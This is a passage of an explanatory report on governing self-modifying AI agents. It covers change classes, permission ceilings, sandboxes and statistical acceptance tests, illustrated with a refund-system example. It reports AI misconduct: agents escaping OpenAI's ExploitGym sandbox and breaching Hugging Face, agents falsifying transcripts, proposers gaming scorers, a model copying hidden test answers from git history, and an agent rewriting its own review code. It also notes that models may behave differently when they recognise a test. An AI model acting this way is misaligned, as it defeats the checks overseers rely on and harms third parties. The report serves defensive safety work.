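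The new model could reproduce three of six invented details, including a home address, that the testers had planted in its training data. In a second trial, the agent's repair removed a restriction that the testers had trained into the model.

Neither trial shows that the agent intended to change itself. Its access let it replace the model, and nobody had told it not to. TechRadar doesn't report how often this happened across repeated runs, so the test shows only that such a change is possible, not that it is common. A review limited to changes in the application's code would have missed the replacement.

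### A fault that later versions inherit

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed faults from one version of a program to the next in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*. They started with correct programs that checked permission before every protected action, then asked language models to make them more efficient. One way is to save the result of a check and repeat the check only when the version number of the user's access token changes. A program that did this passed all the initial tests.

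The researchers then made permission depend on a second grant, held elsewhere. Withdrawing that grant didn't change the token's version number, so the optimised program kept acting without permission. The original program still worked correctly because it checked every time. Of 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised, 22 became unsafe.

Each program had passed its tests, but the tests were out of date. Once the researchers updated them, ordinary editing soon repaired the programs. Systems that chose from an archive using old scores did worse. In 22 of 48 runs, they kept selecting an unsafe program through 100 edits, although the archive held a correct one every time. Rescoring the archive under the new rules made all 48 selections correct on the main test set. With rescoring but only 60 edits, three of the 48 still failed on new combinations of events.

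Rejecting bad candidates doesn't remove a fault in the version already running. In one comparison, there were 14 cases in which the running version and both proposed replacements had all failed. Keeping the running version, which was the usual rule, restored safety in none of these cases, while returning to the original program restored it in all 14.

A faulty version is also a poor starting point for repairs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues gave three weaker models 42 failed programs to repair. After six rounds, 14 programs were still unsafe when the models edited the failed version, compared with one when they edited the original. Stronger models left far fewer failures. All these results come from small, purpose-built permission tasks whose rules the researchers had written out in full, something few businesses can do.

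### The argument for testing and approval

These failures support an argument with four premises:

1. Self-changes persist, so a fault can recur with every new task.
2. Neither people nor programs can reliably predict a change's effects by reading it.
3. The score that a change improves is an imperfect stand-in for what the operator wants.
4. A changed system is a poor judge of itself.

The operator should therefore test each change where its errors can do no harm, check more than the score used to select it, and let someone or something outside the changed system decide whether to release it. Testing is needed mainly because changes persist, their effects are hard to predict, and scores are imperfect, while the case for outside approval depends much more on the claim about systems judging their own changes.

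Persistence is partly a matter of definition, but how long a fault lasts seems to depend largely on whether anyone is looking for it. Mao and colleagues found that mixing ordinary tasks into the updates did not remove an unsafe skill, while Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that their programs recovered quickly once new tests exposed the fault.

There is good laboratory evidence that the effects of a change can be hard to predict. AFlow's revised graph looked harmless, and a small edit can have a large effect. The Rio Times reports that Rikiya Takehi, Omar Khattab and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra edit 0.016% of a small model's weights, which raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. But some effects are predictable. The hyperagent study that Xataka describes added a component that forecasts whether a change will make results worse. On 166 unused programming tasks, the median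 success rate rose to almost 30%, compared with about 22% without the forecasts. The system still runs the final evaluation when the forecast is bad.

Learning skills raised success on ordinary tasks in 15 of Mao and colleagues' 21 combinations, but raised harm on malicious tasks in 17. Chance gains and contaminated evaluation sets can also make scores misleading to an operator. The proposed remedy is limited too, because tests are also imperfect stand-ins. The three programs that failed on new combinations of events show this.

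The premise that a system can't reliably judge its own changes has the weakest support. Shao and colleagues offered agents 371 samples of outside code with hidden malicious parts, and the best model refused to turn them into tools only 7.28% of the time. When told to assess safety first, that model refused 69.0% of the time. This is limited evidence for the premise, because the agents were judging proposed additions rather than changes they had already made, and because a simple instruction helped a great deal. The premise is still plausible, since a change that damages a system's judgement also damages its judgement of that change. But it only supports a check from outside the changed system, and doesn't establish whether a person needs to do it.

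Almost all this evidence comes from experiments that researchers designed to expose failures, so it is a weak guide to how often failures happen in ordinary use. AI companies have had to reverse prompt changes after release, but the companies made those changes, not the AI systems themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes self-improving agents as moving from research prototypes into deployed systems, which makes the frequency of failures a more practical question.

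### When testing is worth its cost

The four premises leave out cost, and the best objections to the argument begin there. Testing pays for itself when

*p* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that the change has a fault the test would catch, *L* is the loss before someone would otherwise notice it, and *C* is the cost of the test plus the benefit lost by waiting.

Suppose a change to the refund system would save $50 a day, and testing it takes two days and costs $100. *C* is then $200, including the $100 in savings lost during testing. If a fault would overpay 30 claims a day by $40 each and go unnoticed for two weeks, *L* is $16,800. Testing is worthwhile if the chance of such a fault is above about 1.2%. A new closing line in the reply could lose the shop at most $70, so the same test would cost more than it could save.

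Delaying a repair can be dangerous as well as expensive. If the deployed version is overpaying claims, each day spent testing the repair costs money. Zhang, Wang and colleagues' results suggest returning to an earlier version that passes the current tests, or stopping the affected actions, while the repair waits. Their fully checked programs still cut running costs by more than 43% on average, but that figure excludes the cost of the checks, which can exceed the savings if a version is used only briefly.

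A quick check can suit a small change. In *It Rewrote Itself*, the pseudonymous programmer lispmeister (2026) describes an agent that made two private functions public and added 63 lines of tests. A second agent ran 236 tests, had a language model review the change, and merged it, all in 56 seconds and without a person. A day earlier, in *First Light*, lispmeister had judged the test suite alone adequate for trivial changes but too shallow for real self-modification.

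Safety checks can also make a system less useful. Mao and colleagues built a filter that removes unsafe steps from skills. On one agent, it cut harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%, but completion of ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.3% to 40.7%. A second version, which first checked that the repaired skill still worked, kept completion at 52.0% with harm at 5.3%.

An operator could instead try small, reversible changes on live tasks, where real customers make requests that nobody thought to put in a test set. But restoring an old prompt doesn't recover a refund or a leaked address, and any memories the system saved in the meantime may make the fault continue. The operator also has to notice the problem. In Shao and colleagues' simulation, the harmful lesson began with a high rating, so a shop that watched only its satisfaction scores might have mistaken it for a success. A live trial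 is safer if the shop limits it to a few requests, caps the payments and has staff check the decisions, but the shop is then still testing the change, on some of its customers.

The objectors are right that many self-changes are harmless. Six of Mao and colleagues' 21 combinations caused no harm in the new session, and clean experience brought the average close to zero. In the permission experiment, the programs Qwen3 Coder had optimised stayed correct after the rules changed. Reviewing every edit in full would waste time and might teach reviewers to approve without reading. But an average rate of 1.5% is above the 1.2% threshold in the refund example, and nobody has measured the rate for systems in ordinary use. The shop can estimate *L* more easily than *p*, because it can see whether a change affects payments or only the wording of a reply.

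## Deciding what a system may change

Before a company can test a change, it has to decide which changes its system may make. The company starts by listing every part that can alter the system's later behaviour. For the refund system, the obvious entries are the prompts, links, memory file and tools. The list should also include the choice of model, the payment credentials, the test cases and the step where staff approve large refunds.

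Some entries are easy to miss because nothing in the shop's own files changes. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, point out that a tool can keep its name and description while the remote service behind it changes. To them, a change matters if the changed part can influence an action that needs permission. A carrier's web page is ordinary input when the system reads it for one case, but it belongs on the list if the system can copy its text into memory.

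### Three classes and four questions

The company then assigns each part to one of three classes:

- **Free to change:** the system may change the part without asking.
- **Changeable after approval:** the system may propose a change, which takes effect only after testing and approval.
- **Fixed:** the system has no means of changing the part. Its owner still can, by a route the system doesn't control.

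*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) gives a strict version of the middle class. An agent can't edit a skill it has loaded unless the operator approves. The log records both approvals and refusals, and an edited skill must pass verification again before the next session.

Four questions decide the class:

- Does the change persist after the current task?
- Does it reach other users?
- Does it widen the system's permissions?
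- Does it alter the tests, the logs or the approval rule?

If every answer is no, the system can be free to change the part. A change that persists or reaches other users normally needs approval, unless the most harm it could do is very small. Any part that alters the tests, logs or approval rule should stay fixed.

Permissions need both approval and a fixed limit. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that installs a software package. The agent can now do whatever the package can do, so the earlier approval no longer describes it. Zhang and Zhang propose a ceiling *B*, the set of effects that the user allows when first authorising the agent. The agent's active permissions *P* are whatever the system currently proposes, cut down to what lies within the ceiling:

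*P* = *P*(proposed) ∩ *B*

The shop might let the system pay refunds of up to $50 at first and up to $100 once it has a good record, but never more than $100 without staff involvement, however good the record. The system produces much of its own record, so a ceiling that rose with the record would be partly under the system's control. Zhang and Zhang prove that such an agent stays below the ceiling if every action passes through a monitor that the agent can't modify and that knows the action's full effects. They have not measured how well this works in practice.

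How easily people can read and undo a change also matters. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) argues that memory is harder to govern than an agent's written description of itself, because people can read a saved memory without knowing how strongly it will affect later decisions. In one experiment, Tallam rewrote an agent's self-description to make the agent more decisive and let it save memories while users rewarded speed. He then restored the original description but kept the memories. A second model rated the agent's decisiveness at 2.0 with the original description, 7.0 after the edit and 5.4 after the restoration, so about two-thirds of the shift remained. The experiment used only five test tasks and had no comparison agent that saved memories under the original description, so the users' preferences alone may explain much of the remaining shift.

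### The refund system, part by part

| Part | Example of a change | What decides the class | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for one request | Look up the order before the policy | Ends with the request | Free |
| Closing line of the reply | Thank the customer differently | Persists, but costs little and is easy to undo | Free |
| Deciding prompt | Ask for a photograph only when the description is unclear | Persists and affects payments to everyone | After approval |
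| Memory file | Give full refunds to customers who mention a lawyer | One customer's case affects others | After approval |
| Saved plan | Reuse one late-parcel plan for all late parcels | Persists and reaches other customers | After approval |
| Tools | Fetch the carrier's delivery record | Widens access and brings in outside text | After approval |
| Choice of model | Switch to a cheaper model | Can alter every decision | After approval |
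| Staff check on refunds above $100 | Raise the threshold to $500 | Removes a limit on payments | Fixed |
| Payment credentials and daily spending limit | Raise the limit | Widens permissions beyond the ceiling | Fixed |
| Test cases and acceptance rule | Drop the damage claims from the tests | Alters the tests | Fixed |
| Logs and stop switch | Keep only successful runs in the log | Hides faults or prevents a halt | Fixed |

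The shop can set different rules for different pieces of a part only if its scaffold can enforce them. If the closing line sits in the same file as the rest of the reply prompt, and the scaffold can't control edits to that line separately, any change to the prompt needs approval. The system could change a note about one customer's preferred language without approval if the scaffold loads the note only for that customer.

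*SafeCoEvo* (2026) gives an example of a written boundary. Its agent updates safety instructions between tasks and may edit a short list of files, which hold an addition to the system prompt, saved lessons, skills, lessons about permissions and a guard policy. The instructions forbid it to change the evaluator, the test data, the model settings, the tools, the runtime code or the graph. The list is precise enough that a program could enforce it by rejecting writes to any other file, which is safer than relying on the agent to follow instructions. But the list includes the guard policy, and under the four questions, changes to that policy should at least require approval.

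### Plans

The class of a plan depends on how long the plan lasts. Suppose the refund system plans to fetch the carrier's record, but the carrier's site is down, so it asks the customer for the delivery notice instead. The shop can usually let the system make such revisions without approval, because the new plan lasts only until the refund request is handled and every step stays within the approved limits. A $900 refund still needs staff approval, whatever plan led to it. If every revision needed approval, the system would stop whenever something unexpected happened.

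The limits have to apply to each action, because a revised plan can lead to riskier work without any change to the system's parts. Zhang and Zhang give the example of a coding agent that keeps the same model and tools but moves from testing code to publishing it, which permission to test doesn't cover.

Storing the revised plan for reuse is a persistent change. *Agentic Plan Caching* (2025) describes a system that extracts plan templates from the logs of finished tasks and adapts them to similar tasks, because planning accounts for most of the model's computation. If the refund system did this, it might keep asking customers for delivery notices after the carrier's site was working again. A dishonest customer could then supply a false notice that the carrier's record would have contradicted.

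A plan can also go out of date when the facts behind it change. In an exploratory test of 30 runs, *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (2026) found that 28 plans relied on a requirement that had since changed. In 15 of those runs, the agent carrying out the plan had received the update but still took the wrong action. In ten it took the right action despite the plan, and in the other three it had not received the update. These plans went out of date within a single workflow, so a plan that the shop stores for months has far more time to do so. The shop could record the version of the refund policy with each saved plan and discard the plan when the policy changes.

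### Parts that belong outside the system's reach

The evaluator, credentials, budget, logs and stop mechanism let the shop detect and limit faults in everything else. A bad change to one of them can therefore disable the check on many other changes.

If the system can edit the evaluator that scores candidates, the search may raise scores by making the test easier, even if no person or model intends to cheat.

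Credentials should stay with a separate service. *Agent libOS* (2026) lets an agent's prompts, tools, skills and generated code evolve, but software beneath them checks permission whenever an operation runs. In the shop, the payment node would send a request to a payment service that holds the bank credentials. Even if the node were rewritten, the service would still reject any sum above $100 without a record of staff approval.

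A budget set outside the system limits the loss from a runaway process. It also makes scores comparable, because a candidate can't score higher simply by spending more on each task.

Logs need the same separation. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) points out that current agents write their own transcripts into files that their tools can modify, so an investigator who suspects a fault has only a record that the faulty system could have altered. The stop mechanism has to work even when the agent is malfunctioning, so a separate process should receive the stop command and end the agent's processes.

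### Ouroboros

*Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev et al., 2026) describes an agent that rewrites its own core code while its operator keeps the power to halt it. A launcher and supervisor are separate from the code the agent may edit. The owner chooses one of three modes. "Light" blocks the agent's edits to its own code, "advanced" allows ordinary edits but protects the files that govern the agent, and "pro" allows edits to those files too, subject to review. Switching from advanced to pro moves the governing files from the fixed class to the approval class.

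For each proposed change, the software runs automatic checks and computes a fingerprint of the edited text. A panel of language models then reviews the change against a written constitution. If the fingerprint differs after the review, the software cancels the change, so the agent can't get one version approved and install another. Ordinary tools can't raise the spending limit. When the operator sends the command "/panic", the supervisor reads it before the agent does and ends every process.

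Hope, the longest-running published deployment, began in February 2026. By 6 August it had dealt with about 3,600 people and made 1,085 changes to its own code. People could suggest changes, but Hope decided which to pursue. Reviewers blocked 63.5% of recent attempts. Razzhigaev and colleagues found no record of Hope resisting a shutdown.

All these results are self-reported and come from one deployment. The reviewers block many changes, but the block rate doesn't measure whether those changes should have been blocked. Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that language-model reviewers may share the agent's blind spots. They also report that Ouroboros scored 86.97% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, and describe this as the best result so far. They switched self-modification off for that test, so the score doesn't measure whether live changes are safe.

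The review code is also in the repository that Hope edits. Hope's reviews of its own code had been failing because the material was too long for the model, so Hope rewrote the program that selects which files those reviews include. The repair may well have been sensible, but it altered a check on later changes, and under the four questions that decision would belong to the owner. The operator could halt Hope, but that would help with a mistake in the program only if the operator noticed it.

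### A statistical reason for limits

Limits also affect whether a system can learn anything reliable from its tests. Suppose the refund system could write a separate exception for each of its 200 test requests. It would decide all 200 correctly without learning anything about how to decide a new request. Success on past cases is not evidence that a system will handle new ones if it could have fitted almost any set of answers.

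Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, turn this into a theorem. They measure the flexibility of a set of decision rules by its VC dimension, the largest number of cases for which the set contains a rule for every possible combination of yes and no answers. In their example, a learner classifies points on a line by whether a polynomial is positive or negative. A polynomial of degree *d* gives a VC dimension of *d* + 1. Each extra degree lets the learner fit one more point, so each increase can look like an improvement. If nothing limits the degree, the VC dimension grows without limit.

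Let *G* be every decision rule the system could reach through the self-changes its policy allows. The theorem states that the standard guarantee of learning survives if and only if

VC(*G*) ≤ *K* for some finite *K*

The bound guarantees that some number of examples is enough to find, with high probability, a rule nearly as good as the best in *G*, whatever kind of cases the system faces. Without it, no number of examples is enough for every kind of case. Limiting each version separately doesn't solve the problem, because many small sets of rules can together form an unlimited one.

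Wang and colleagues derive two conditions for accepting a change. The candidate must belong to a family of rules with capacity at most *K*, a limit that people fix in advance. Its error on a separate validation set must be lower than the incumbent's by at least 2ε + τ, where ε allows for misleading test results and τ is the smallest real improvement worth accepting. With high probability, every accepted change then reduces the true error by at least τ. If the error starts at 30%, the best rule in the family has an error of 10%, and τ is two percentage points, the system can accept at most ten changes.

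The rule needs a lot of data. The allowance ε shrinks roughly as √((*K* + log(1/δ))/*n*), where *n* is the number of validation cases and δ is the accepted risk of being misled. With *K* = 10, δ = 5% and the unstated constant set to 1, the shop's 200 requests give an ε of about 0.25. A candidate would have to cut the error by more than 50 percentage points to pass. Reducing that requirement to five points, before adding τ, would take about 21,000 requests.

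The theorem assumes that cases are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, that training and validation cases are separate, and that errors are measured on a bounded scale. It treats one kind of self-change at a time, so a system that changes several parts together needs a limit on the whole combination. The acceptance rule also assumes that each version uses the rule that best fits the training cases, and that people set the limits before seeing the validation results.

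The shop would break some of these assumptions. Customers who learn that mentioning a lawyer brings a refund will write different messages, so the distribution changes. Wang and colleagues also leave open how to calculate a usable capacity limit when several parts change together. A real computer's finite storage limits the rules it can reach, but that limit is far too large for a few hundred tests to support a useful guarantee. The system may still work without the guarantee, since large models often do better on new cases than worst-case theory predicts.

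The acceptance rule's guarantee also holds only if the system cannot edit the rule, or if every edit preserves the same limit. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) finds that no automatic gate that always reaches a decision can both reject every non-improvement and accept every available improvement. This is because a candidate could run a copy of the gate on itself and behave badly only if the gate would accept it. Limiting the length of each evaluation and the number of proposals restores a guarantee, but only for the score that the limited evaluation measures.

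### Whether fixed parts hold back improvement

In *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) argue that fixed, human-designed improvement loops adapt poorly to new tasks and to more capable agents. In the hyperagents paper, Zhang and colleagues add that a system can improve only within the limits of the fixed agent that modifies it. Adding another agent to modify that one only shifts the limit to the new agent.

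*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) extends the objection to cover the evaluator. In its method, evaluators evolve along with the agents they score. The resulting coding agents beat a baseline system on both coding benchmarks. The method also made agents better at writing papers and proofs, which a fixed benchmark can't score directly.

A company can let a system search freely for improvements and still control which ones are accepted. Hyperagents rewrite the part of themselves that proposes changes, but the program that scores the results stays fixed. The Red Queen machine does change its objective, but only between stages of the search, and a company could require the owner's approval before each of those changes.

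*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that an agent can still improve when the upper layer is fixed. The paper's system, AIDE², rewrites an agent that does AI research tasks. During the main run, the proposer, the selection rule, the hidden scoring data and the budget for each task stayed fixed. Over eight days, the system accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites, and the agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that people had developed over two years. The final agent also matched or beat the human-developed agent on four benchmarks not used for selection.

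Two further runs accepted only two and four rewrites. Srikanth and colleagues work for Weco AI, the company that built both systems, so an independent replication would be valuable. They didn't test a version with an editable selection rule, so the experiment can't show how much more the system might have gained from one.

The drawback raised in the objection is real. If the shop's 200 test requests include none in Portuguese, the system gets no credit for learning to handle Portuguese and may discard a change that would have helped. The owner can add such requests to the test set, because the owner can still change parts that the system is not allowed to change.

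## Building the sandbox for trial runs

An owner's restrictions on access to the tests, credentials and logs help during a trial only if the candidate runs in a sandbox where it can't reach them. The sandbox must also keep the candidate away from live systems and the right answers, and make trials repeatable, so that a difference between the candidate and the incumbent reflects the change and not, for example, files left over from an earlier run.

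### The parts of a sandbox

Suppose the shop wants to try a candidate on its 200 old requests. The scaffold starts a new container, an isolated set of processes with its own file system, and deletes it when the trial ends, so a note the candidate saves to its memory file can't affect the next trial. The incumbent runs in an identical container, with the same model version and the same limits on time and money. A language model can still, by chance, answer the same request differently each time, so the shop needs several trials of each version.

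The container has no network connection unless the task requires one. The refund system normally uses a model, the carrier's delivery records and a payment service. The shop can send model calls through a gateway that forwards nothing else, and replace the other two services with stand-ins. The payment stand-in records that the candidate would have paid $900, but moves no money. The container also holds no real credentials, so even if a wrong network setting lets the candidate reach the real payment service, it can't pay a refund.

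The shop makes the test requests and the refund policy visible inside the container by mounting them as read-only files. Old requests contain names and addresses, so the shop should replace those details before mounting the files. It can also write synthetic requests for cases missing from its archive, though real customers' messages are usually messier than invented ones.

A program outside the container tracks the cost of each run and stops the run if it reaches the limit. The gateway and the stand-ins also write their logs outside the container, where the candidate can't edit them. After the trial, the scaffold copies the candidate's decisions to a second container and scores them there against the staff's answers, which never enter the first container.

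### The Infinity Machine

*Infinity Machine* (Santhanalakshmi Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent that follows this design and that one person runs from a laptop and a cloud account. The agent looks for better solutions that a program can check, such as quantum circuits with fewer steps. It can also propose changes to its own prompts, tools, skills and memory, and to the agent that writes those changes. A separate program, the kernel, holds the scorers, the private tests, the budget and the archive of versions, and the agents can't write to it.

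Each proposer works for up to an hour in a fresh container, with the network off by default and a read-only root file system. It can read the problem, earlier solutions and their public scores. The kernel never mounts the private tests, the scorers or any credentials in that container. The kernel runs and scores the finished solution in another container, and it logs the proposer's tool calls directly instead of relying on the proposer to report them.

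Some protections came from ordinary accidents. One proposer alone spent $7.15 and pushed a session with a $10 budget to $13.88, so the kernel now checks a per-run cap, normally $4, before every model call. Two jobs that started in the same second shared a folder until the operator added random characters to the folder names. A memory limit set too low stopped the check of a valid solution.

The kernel rejects any change the system proposes to itself that touches the kernel's own files. If a change raises the score by more than 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, the kernel holds it for a person to review, because such a jump may come from a fault in the scoring. The kernel has evaluated only one self-change so far, which raised the score by 0.017 and was rejected because it doubled the cost, so the rule for holding changes remains untested.

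Proposers exploited lenient scorers four times, usually within a single round of proposals. In one task, the goal was to find the smallest model that could add ten-digit numbers. A proposer reduced the counted size from five parameters to one by writing the other four into the program as constants, which the counter did not include. In a search for planets in telescope data, a proposer wrote in its notebook that certain weak signals earned uncapped credit, then submitted 279 of them. Of 104 recorded runs in the main experiments, 39 beat the solution they started from, but eight of those 39, about one in five, owed some or all of their gain to a scorer that the operator later corrected.

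The proposers exploited the scoring rule, so they didn't need to see any private tests. On tasks with an exact check, the private test ran the same program again, so a loophole in the public score also existed in the private one. Two private test sets stayed exploitable for a full round until the operator fixed them. For this reason, Santhanalakshmi Ganesan considers the harness a greater remaining risk than the agent. In a later run, an agent wrote a scoring range backwards, so that better solutions would have scored lower, and none of the automatic checks caught it.

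The operator saw no attempts to read the hidden tests or leave a container, but didn't search the transcripts systematically for them. A search might have been worthwhile, because in two of the four cases of gaming, the agent described the exploit in its own report before the operator noticed it in the scores.

### Answers left in the repository

A candidate can sometimes find the answers even when the scaffold appears to have removed them. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) found such a leak in Hyperagents and the Darwin Gödel Machine while studying whether poisoned tests can corrupt self-modifying agents. For Polyglot-style programming exercises, both systems gave the agent a git repository, a folder that keeps past versions of its files. The scaffold reset the folder to a version with only the instructions and an unfinished program, but the version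 with the hidden tests and reference solution remained in the repository's history, where ordinary commands could retrieve it.

In preliminary runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 retrieved both. The proposed fix deletes the history from the agent's container. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, who built Hyperagents, confirmed the problem and the fix.

With the leak in place, a solved exercise could mean that the agent wrote the program or copied one. This is especially harmful in a self-improvement loop. A change that makes an agent better at searching files can also make it better at finding the answers, and the loop would keep that change as if it had improved the agent's coding.

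Roesner and Kohno don't show that the leak inflated any published score, and they note that the older models in the original experiments may not have used it. Copying was probably at most occasional, because an agent that routinely copied the reference solutions would pass nearly every exercise, and the best Darwin agent passed 30.7% of the full Polyglot benchmark. Some of its gain could still have come from copying, which only the transcripts could confirm or rule out.

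Sonnet 4.5 was the only model they tried that exposed the leak, so a sandbox that seems sound with one model needs to be inspected again when the model changes. Building the container from the few files a task needs is safer than removing the answers from a full copy. In their own tasks, Roesner and Kohno add the tests and the reference solution only when scoring begins.

### Environments that failed to isolate agents

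In July 2026, agents escaped from a sandbox that OpenAI had tested and validated. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that its released products use, to measure the models' full ability. The agents had no direct internet access but could install software through an internal package service. They used flaws in that service to reach the internet, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. They also compromised some of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

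Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI had meant to isolate about 1,200 agents from one another, but they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

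The agents' main motive seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked. Many had already found a way to produce the expected answers, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the scorer would also check how they got them. OpenAI says the scorer didn't check this. Keeping the scorer out of the sandbox didn't stop the agents from looking for information about it elsewhere.

Impossible tasks also contributed. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Anyone building a sandbox should therefore check that the tasks can be solved, and give the agent an accepted way to report one that can't.

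People also missed warnings. OpenAI's technical report says an internal team saw disallowed internet access in late May. On June 27, responders traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI took the damaged package service offline on July 5 and resumed the tests two days later. It was monitoring the written reasoning of many other agents, but not of the agents in these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

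The reports differ on whether the logs remained reliable. Wijk and colleagues examined transcripts and found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of them. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Wijk and colleagues hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication, so they couldn't address the difference.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests, and it found that its models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the three incidents occurred across six of the 141,006 runs reviewed. Anthropic blamed misconfigured third-party environments. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the models could reach the internet. Mexico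 Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* dates the earliest incident to April, so the problem went unnoticed for about three months.

Since the July incident, OpenAI has built more network controls meant to stop a single compromised workload or service from opening a route to the internet on its own. In late August, it was still delaying its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards in smaller runs.

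The agents in these incidents were being tested or trained, not rewriting themselves. In July and in Anthropic's tests, they were assigned to attack software. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often a candidate refund system would escape, but they show that isolation can fail because a capable agent finds an unknown flaw, or because someone misconfigures the network and nobody checks.

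A small team is more likely to make the configuration mistake. Before each trial, a short program in the container could try to reach an outside address and cancel the trial if it connects. That check wouldn't have prevented the July incident, because the agents got out through a service OpenAI had deliberately made available. OpenAI concludes that no single control should be considered fully robust and recommends using several independent ones. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

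Keeping the shop's real credentials out of the container limits the damage if the network block fails. This protects the shop better than it protects anyone else, because an agent that reaches the internet can still find other people's credentials there. The July agents got into Hugging Face with the help of credentials that other people had accidentally exposed online.

### Customers, rare events and recognisable tests

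Even a sandbox that never leaks can only test the candidate on the situations the shop includes. The 200 old requests came from customers using earlier versions of the system, and customers will adapt to a new one. The old requests also contain no answers to any new questions the candidate asks. The shop could have a language model play the customer, but the trial would depend on how well that model imitates real people.

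Rare events are hard to catch for a simpler reason. If a fault affects a fraction *p* of requests, the probability that none of *n* randomly chosen requests reveals it is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

A trial on 200 requests has an 82% chance of missing a fault that affects one request in 1,000. The shop would need about 3,000 requests for a 95% chance of including at least one affected case. It can write test cases for rare events, such as two customers claiming for the same parcel, but only those it thinks of.

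The test itself may also change how the model behaves. After the July incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with ChatGPT's production harness and system prompt. A trial can therefore be badly misleading if the scaffold in the sandbox differs from the one customers will use. The comparison changed the model's instructions and surroundings together, so we can't tell from it whether the model recognised a test.

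Models sometimes reason about whether they are being tested and how. The July agents spent days on theories about their scorer. Mexico Business News reports that all three models in Anthropic's incidents mistakenly assumed they were still in a simulation. A model that mistakes the real world for a test may do damage it would otherwise avoid. If it correctly recognises a test, it may be more careful there than it is with customers, which would make it look safer than it is.

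In the shop's sandbox, the clues that a run is a trial might be order numbers that begin with "TEST" or a payment service that always responds instantly. Using copies of real requests and realistic delays would remove some of these clues. A self-modifying system could come to depend on them even without any intent to deceive. If a candidate sends large refunds to staff for approval only when the order number looks like a test, it will pass every trial, and the loop will keep it. Staff would have to compare the candidate's decisions in the sandbox with its decisions on real requests to find that fault.

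## Testing whether a change is an improvement

After a sandbox trial, the shop has results from both the incumbent and the candidate on the same 200 requests. The simplest acceptance rule is to keep the candidate if it got more requests right. Researchers call this greedy acceptance, and most self-improving systems use some version of it. It can work well enough for a single large improvement. But when a system applies it hundreds of times, some candidates that are no better than the incumbent score higher by luck, and the system keeps them.

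### How luck passes for progress

Suppose a candidate rewords the deciding prompt without making it any better. It gets the same result as the incumbent on 190 requests, and on the other ten, chance decides which version is right. The candidate comes out ahead if it wins at least six of ten coin flips:

P(6 or more wins) = (210 + 120 + 45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 ≈ 0.38

Greedy acceptance would keep about 38 of 100 worthless candidates. Even a slightly harmful candidate, with a 40% chance of winning each disagreement, beats the incumbent 17% of the time. Many systems also write several candidates at once and keep the best. If four worthless candidates have independent results, the chance that at least one beats the incumbent is 85%.

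Luck can make a large difference on real coding tasks too. In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026), a coding agent fixed 29 of 52 bugs from SWE-bench Verified. A second run with a self-editing component switched on fixed 36, but according to the logs, the component had accepted no edits. Sengupta attributes the higher count to chance, although the component could keep good bug fixes from versions it had rejected. Greedy acceptance would have treated the difference as a gain of 13 percentage points.

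Picking the version with the highest of several noisy scores tends to pick a lucky one, so its score usually overstates its ability. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. To measure it, Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions in a loop and checked the results on 600 tasks that the loop never used. When greedy loops chose between versions on 16 tasks, the final score was 13 to 20 points too high, compared with 1 to 5 points on 256 tasks. After the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction, only 4% to 39% of proposals improved on the version they were meant to replace, depending on the setting.

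Reusing the same tasks is also a problem because the proposer learns from its failures on them and writes changes that fit them. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) describes a stress test in which a system used the same 20 questions to propose and check its changes. Its average score on them rose by 24.4 points, but its gain on 100 separate questions was smaller.

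### Comparing the versions task by task

A candidate that raises the score from 150 to 154 might have fixed four requests and broken none, or fixed 24 and broken 20. A paired test distinguishes these cases by running both versions on the same requests. It excludes requests that both versions get right or both get wrong. Of the remaining *m* requests, the candidate gets *w* right, and the other *m* − *w* are regressions.

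If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, each disagreement is at best a fair coin flip for it. The *p*-value is the probability that fair flips would produce at least as many wins as the shop observed:

*p* = P(Binomial(*m*, ½) ≥ *w*)

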